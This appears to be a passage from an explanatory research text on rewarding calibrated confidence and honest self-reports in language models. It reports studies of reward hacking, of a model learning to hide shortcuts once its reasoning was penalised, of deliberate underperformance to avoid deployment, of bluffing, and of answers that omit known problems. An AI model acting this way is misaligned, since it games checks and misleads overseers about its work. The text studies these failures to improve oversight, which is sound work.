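Only the term (q − p)² depends on the stated confidence, and it is smallest when q equals p. If p is 0.7, stating 0.7 gives an average score of 0.21, stating 0.9 gives 0.25, and stating 1 gives 0.30. The Brier score is therefore a proper scoring rule, like the ownership loss.

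The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination, so a forecaster that is less useful to an overseer can get a better score. In the earlier ten-claim example, the model that gave every claim 0.7 scores 0.21. The model that gave the true claims 0.99 and the false ones 0.95 scores 0.27, which is worse, although it ranks every true claim above every false one.

The remaining term, p(1 − p), depends on the claim but not on the stated confidence. This matters when the model also chooses what to claim.

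| Claim | Probability that it is true | Best possible average score |
|---|---|---|
| "She was born in 1871." | 0.6 | 0.24 |
| "She was born in the nineteenth century." | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| "She was born." | 1 | 0 |
| "She was born on the Moon." | 0 | 0 |

A model graded by its average Brier score would score best by writing trivial truths, or absurd falsehoods with a confidence of zero. Its confidences would be perfectly calibrated, but only on claims that nobody needed to check. *Think Through Uncertainty* avoids this by training confidence on pairs of outputs with identical claims.

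### Rewarding correct answers and calibration together

The usual reward for training a reasoning model is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract the Brier score from this reward. With z equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R=z-(q-z)^2.$$

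If the model states its true probability of being right, p, the average reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². This rises with p, starting from zero for an answer that is certainly wrong, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct and stating its confidence accurately.

Not every proper scoring rule works here. If the logarithmic score replaces the Brier score, the average reward is p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p). At p = 0.5 this is −0.19, whereas a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of zero earns 0. The model would therefore get more reward by answering wrongly on purpose whenever its chance of being right was below about 65%.

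Damani and colleagues tested their reward by training a 7-billion-parameter model on questions that require facts from two paragraphs. For two thirds of the questions, they removed one or both paragraphs. They then tested the model on six other sets of questions that it had not trained on.

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind of question: ordinary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
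| Ordinary reward, with a separate model judging confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 |
| Combined reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Other questions: ordinary reward | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Ordinary reward, with a separate model judging confidence | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Combined reward | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

With the ordinary reward, the calibration error equaled the share of wrong answers, as expected from a model that is almost always 100% confident. The combined reward largely corrected this with little loss of accuracy, but the calibration error was still 0.21 on unfamiliar questions. The model's confidence was also far from perfect at ranking answers. On the original questions, the average probability of the answer's tokens ranked them slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.72, though it was badly calibrated.

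The model judged its own answers better than the separate model did, especially on unfamiliar questions. Damani and colleagues suggest that the model may benefit from the internal representations it used to find the answer, in which case its confidence would reflect more than an outside opinion. They also offer other explanations, such as its practice in reasoning about uncertainty, and the experiment doesn't separate them. A later method, *RL-ARC* (2026), uses the same combined reward and also has the model state its confidence during its reasoning.

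In these experiments, the question determined what the model had to claim. When the model writes a biography, it chooses its own claims, and p² is still highest for trivial ones, so a developer would also have to reward relevance or detail.

A reward that favours honesty from a capable model may teach a less capable one to bluff. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) studies cases where a model earns one reward for an attempt that a checker accepts and another for bluffing. If those rewards are 1 and 0.5 and the model succeeds 47% of the time, an attempt earns 0.47 on average, slightly less than a bluff. Training then makes attempts rarer but more successful. If the success rate passes 50% while attempts are still common, honesty recovers. In some runs, honesty fell from 37–51% to 4–15% before slowly rising again. When an attempt was initially worth about 92–95% as much as a bluff, the outcome of a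 run depended on chance.

### A penalty on written reasoning

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. A shortcut is a way to earn reward without doing the task properly, such as writing code that passes the tests but doesn't work. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by the frequency of related words, fell by 61%. But signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

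If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number that went unmentioned rose from 11 to 46. An overseer who monitored only the wording would have seen a great improvement while the behaviour got worse. The run was small and didn't contribute to any model that Google released. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall.

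Suppose taking a shortcut adds 0.5 to the reward and mentioning it subtracts 0.7. Taking the shortcut and mentioning it then changes the reward by −0.2, avoiding it by 0, and taking it without mentioning it by 0.5. Training reinforces behavior that gets more reward, so the model can learn not to mention the shortcut without planning to hide anything.

Unlike a numerical auxiliary prediction, written reasoning has no target of its own, such as a finished game, that would correct it. The model also reads its reasoning while it writes the answer, whereas KataGo's search never reads the ownership map. We therefore can't use the figures from Google's run to estimate how much a similar penalty would distort a map or a confidence score.

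The incentive does carry over, and for a number with an outcome target one can calculate its effect. Suppose users dislike low confidence, so a developer adds a penalty of k(1 − q) to the Brier score. The model then does best to state

$$q=p+\frac{k}{2},$$

up to a maximum of 1. With k = 0.2, it reports a 70% claim as 80% and every claim above 90% as certain. Below 90%, the order of the claims survives, and a developer who knew k could subtract the excess. No such correction can recover a shortcut that the model's reasoning never mentions.

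### Confessions

Another approach is to ask the model for a report after its answer and reward the report separately. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking trained this way. In the report, called a confession, the model lists every instruction its answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgements. A separate model grades the confession only on honesty and completeness. The model can therefore earn reward for admitting to a shortcut, and the admission doesn't reduce the reward for its answer.

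OpenAI tested the model on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the probability that it broke an instruction and then failed to confess was 4.4%. As worded, this is a share of all answers, so it depends on how often the model misbehaved. The model would have failed to confess to 11% of its violations if 40% of its answers broke an instruction, but 44% if only 10% did.

The grader isn't told whether the model followed its instructions, so the model might learn to deceive it. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that telling the truth is usually easier. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of tricking the tests, so it gets more reward on average by tricking them. If a false confession would also fool its grader 50% of the time, but an honest one would convince it 80% of the time because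 the model can point to the line of code that cheats, then the honest confession gets more reward on average. The argument is weaker when misbehaviour leaves no evidence that the grader can check. A confession that states whatever the grader would conclude could then score as well as an honest one, much as a human simulator matches human labels.

OpenAI tested this argument with a weak grader that was bad at counting words. The model had to write sentences of exact lengths, and it learned to put "(12)" after a sentence that didn't have twelve words. The grader increasingly accepted such answers. The same grader also scored the model's confessions, which still became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly every violation.

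Nearly all the missed violations occurred because the instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't realize it had made a mistake. This eases the worry about deception, but confessions can't reveal mistakes the model doesn't recognize, just as an ownership map can't reveal that a group is dead when the model believes it is safe.

Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after training. When the model had misbehaved, training mainly made it more likely to say it had failed to follow an instruction, rather than that it was unsure. This could be because the model became more thorough or because it became more honest. A better test of honesty would use cases where the model lied in its confession before training.

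On one test, the confessions seemed to get worse. The model had learned from its instructions that a score above 50% would prevent its deployment, and it sometimes gave wrong answers on purpose. In most of the apparent failures, it admitted the wrong answers but not why it gave them. Barak and colleagues also found that a monitor reading confessions often did worse than one reading the model's reasoning, although many of these tests looked at whether a hint or bias had influenced the model, not whether it had broken a rule. They warn that a model might honestly provide everything the report requires and still leave out a problem nobody thought to ask about.

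The reward for a confession doesn't count towards the reward for the answer, but training on it changes the same weights that produce the answer. *Split Personality Training* (2026) puts the honest reporter in a small set of added weights that are switched off while the main model answers, so training the reporter doesn't affect the answers.

### What later self-reports contain

Self-reports can reflect what a model has learned to do. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) trained a model to answer in French whenever a trigger appeared. The model's reports of this habit stayed near zero until it had acquired the habit, then rose above 50%. If the model had only been repeating what it saw in its training data, it could have reported the habit from the start.

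But models also confess to things they may not do. *Did you lie?* (2026) reports that Llama 3.3 70B admitted to four traits that nobody had trained into it, such as inventing citations, on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions, while two Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%. Some of Llama's confessions may have been true, since language models can invent citations without special training.

An itemized report may reveal no more than the answer it accompanies. Rocchia (2026), in *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied*, gave GPT-5.6 Sol 100 records of an AI agent's work. In each, a database query never returned its results, and the user then asked a question that only those results could answer. The model had to answer and, in the same response, fill in a structured record with a place for unresolved matters.

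The model mentioned the missing results in 30 of the records and in all 30 accompanying answers. In the other 70 records, it wrote that nothing remained open, and it left the problem out of those answers too. The model could recognize the problem, because it did so in all 110 cases where Rocchia asked directly whether any data was missing. Adding "Be honest in your response" to the original request, with no record, reduced the share of answers that left out the problem from 73% to 9%.

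The result shows that a form with a space for problems is not enough to make a model report one it could identify. Confessions may not fail in the same way, because nobody had trained the model to write these records and it wrote each one straight after its answer.

### Rewarding faithfulness itself

Even an accurate report may play no part in the decision it describes. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, tried to correct this by rewarding faithfulness directly. The driving model they studied describes the scene, justifies a manoeuvre, names it, and then plots the car's path. A second model, Pinocchio, runs five consistency checks, including whether the description matches the camera image and whether the path matches the justification. The driving model earns reward for passing these checks and for plotting a path close to an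 expert's.

The researchers compared this with several other rewards on about 20,000 driving scenes from Germany.

| What the reward was based on | Responses consistent on all five checks | Average path error |
|---|---|---|
| No reward training | 27.7% | 6.12 |
| Path accuracy alone | 43.4% | 4.17 |
| Similarity to an expert's reasoning | 57.5% | 4.28 |
| Whether the reasoning predicts the final answer | 25.0% | 5.55 |
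| The effect of swapping in other reasoning | 43.9% | 4.20 |
| Path accuracy and Pinocchio's checks | 61.4% | 4.32 |

Pinocchio's reward made the reasoning much more consistent, but path error was about 4% higher than with a reward for accuracy alone. A model that chose its path directly from the camera image and then wrote a justification to match would still pass every check. Foutter and colleagues acknowledge this, calling consistency necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. A direct test would be to change "keep lane" to "turn right" in the reasoning and see whether the path turns right.

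The reward based on swapped reasoning comes closer to such a test. It barely improved consistency, which is the wrong measure for it because a model might come to depend more on its reasoning without writing more consistent reasoning. The consistency measure is also somewhat biased towards Pinocchio, because the Gemini model that judged the final responses also supplied Pinocchio's training labels.

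The researchers then added hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 scenes to see whether both the reasoning and the path would respond. The model trained with Pinocchio succeeded in 7.6% of scenes, compared with 4.5% for the model trained on path accuracy alone. The difference is about two scenes, which is too few to show that consistent reasoning makes driving safer.

Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, tried to reward dependence itself. Their model, Qwen3-8B, followed a group conversation and decided at each point whether to speak or stay silent. Its reward was

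$$r=z\,(1+0.3\,d)$$

where z is 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a wrong one, and d is 1 if cutting the reasoning short would have changed the decision. A correct decision that depended on the full reasoning therefore earned 1.3 instead of 1.

Training with this reward didn't make decisions more dependent on the reasoning, probably because the model tends to speak when it can't reason. With reasoning switched off, it spoke at 98.9% of the moments when it should have stayed silent, and cutting its reasoning short pushed it towards the same behaviour. If the model correctly stays silent after full reasoning but speaks when the reasoning stops halfway, it earns the bonus even if the missing half contained no reason for silence.

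Mendi and Bent checked this by replacing the missing reasoning with neutral filler of the same length. The filler changed more decisions than cutting the reasoning did. Keeping the first half of the real reasoning brought decisions closer to those the model made with the full reasoning. The content therefore had some influence, but much less than the cuts alone suggested.

The model's reasons looked better after training. They named the correct kind of problem in the conversation 47.4% of the time, compared with 37.8% before training and 42.5% after training on accuracy alone. Someone judging faithfulness by how sensible the reasons were would have seen progress, although the model's decisions didn't depend on them more. Small differences between the rewards are hard to interpret, because results varied more across three runs with the same accuracy reward than between the two rewards.

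Mendi and Bent propose rewards that compare real reasoning with filler, which would remove the bonus for simply having text there. But a model might still earn the reward by first arguing for the wrong decision and then reversing itself, so developers would need a test that isn't part of the reward. For this reason, Mendi and Bent kept their probes of the network's internal activity out of the reward, and the probes also showed little change.
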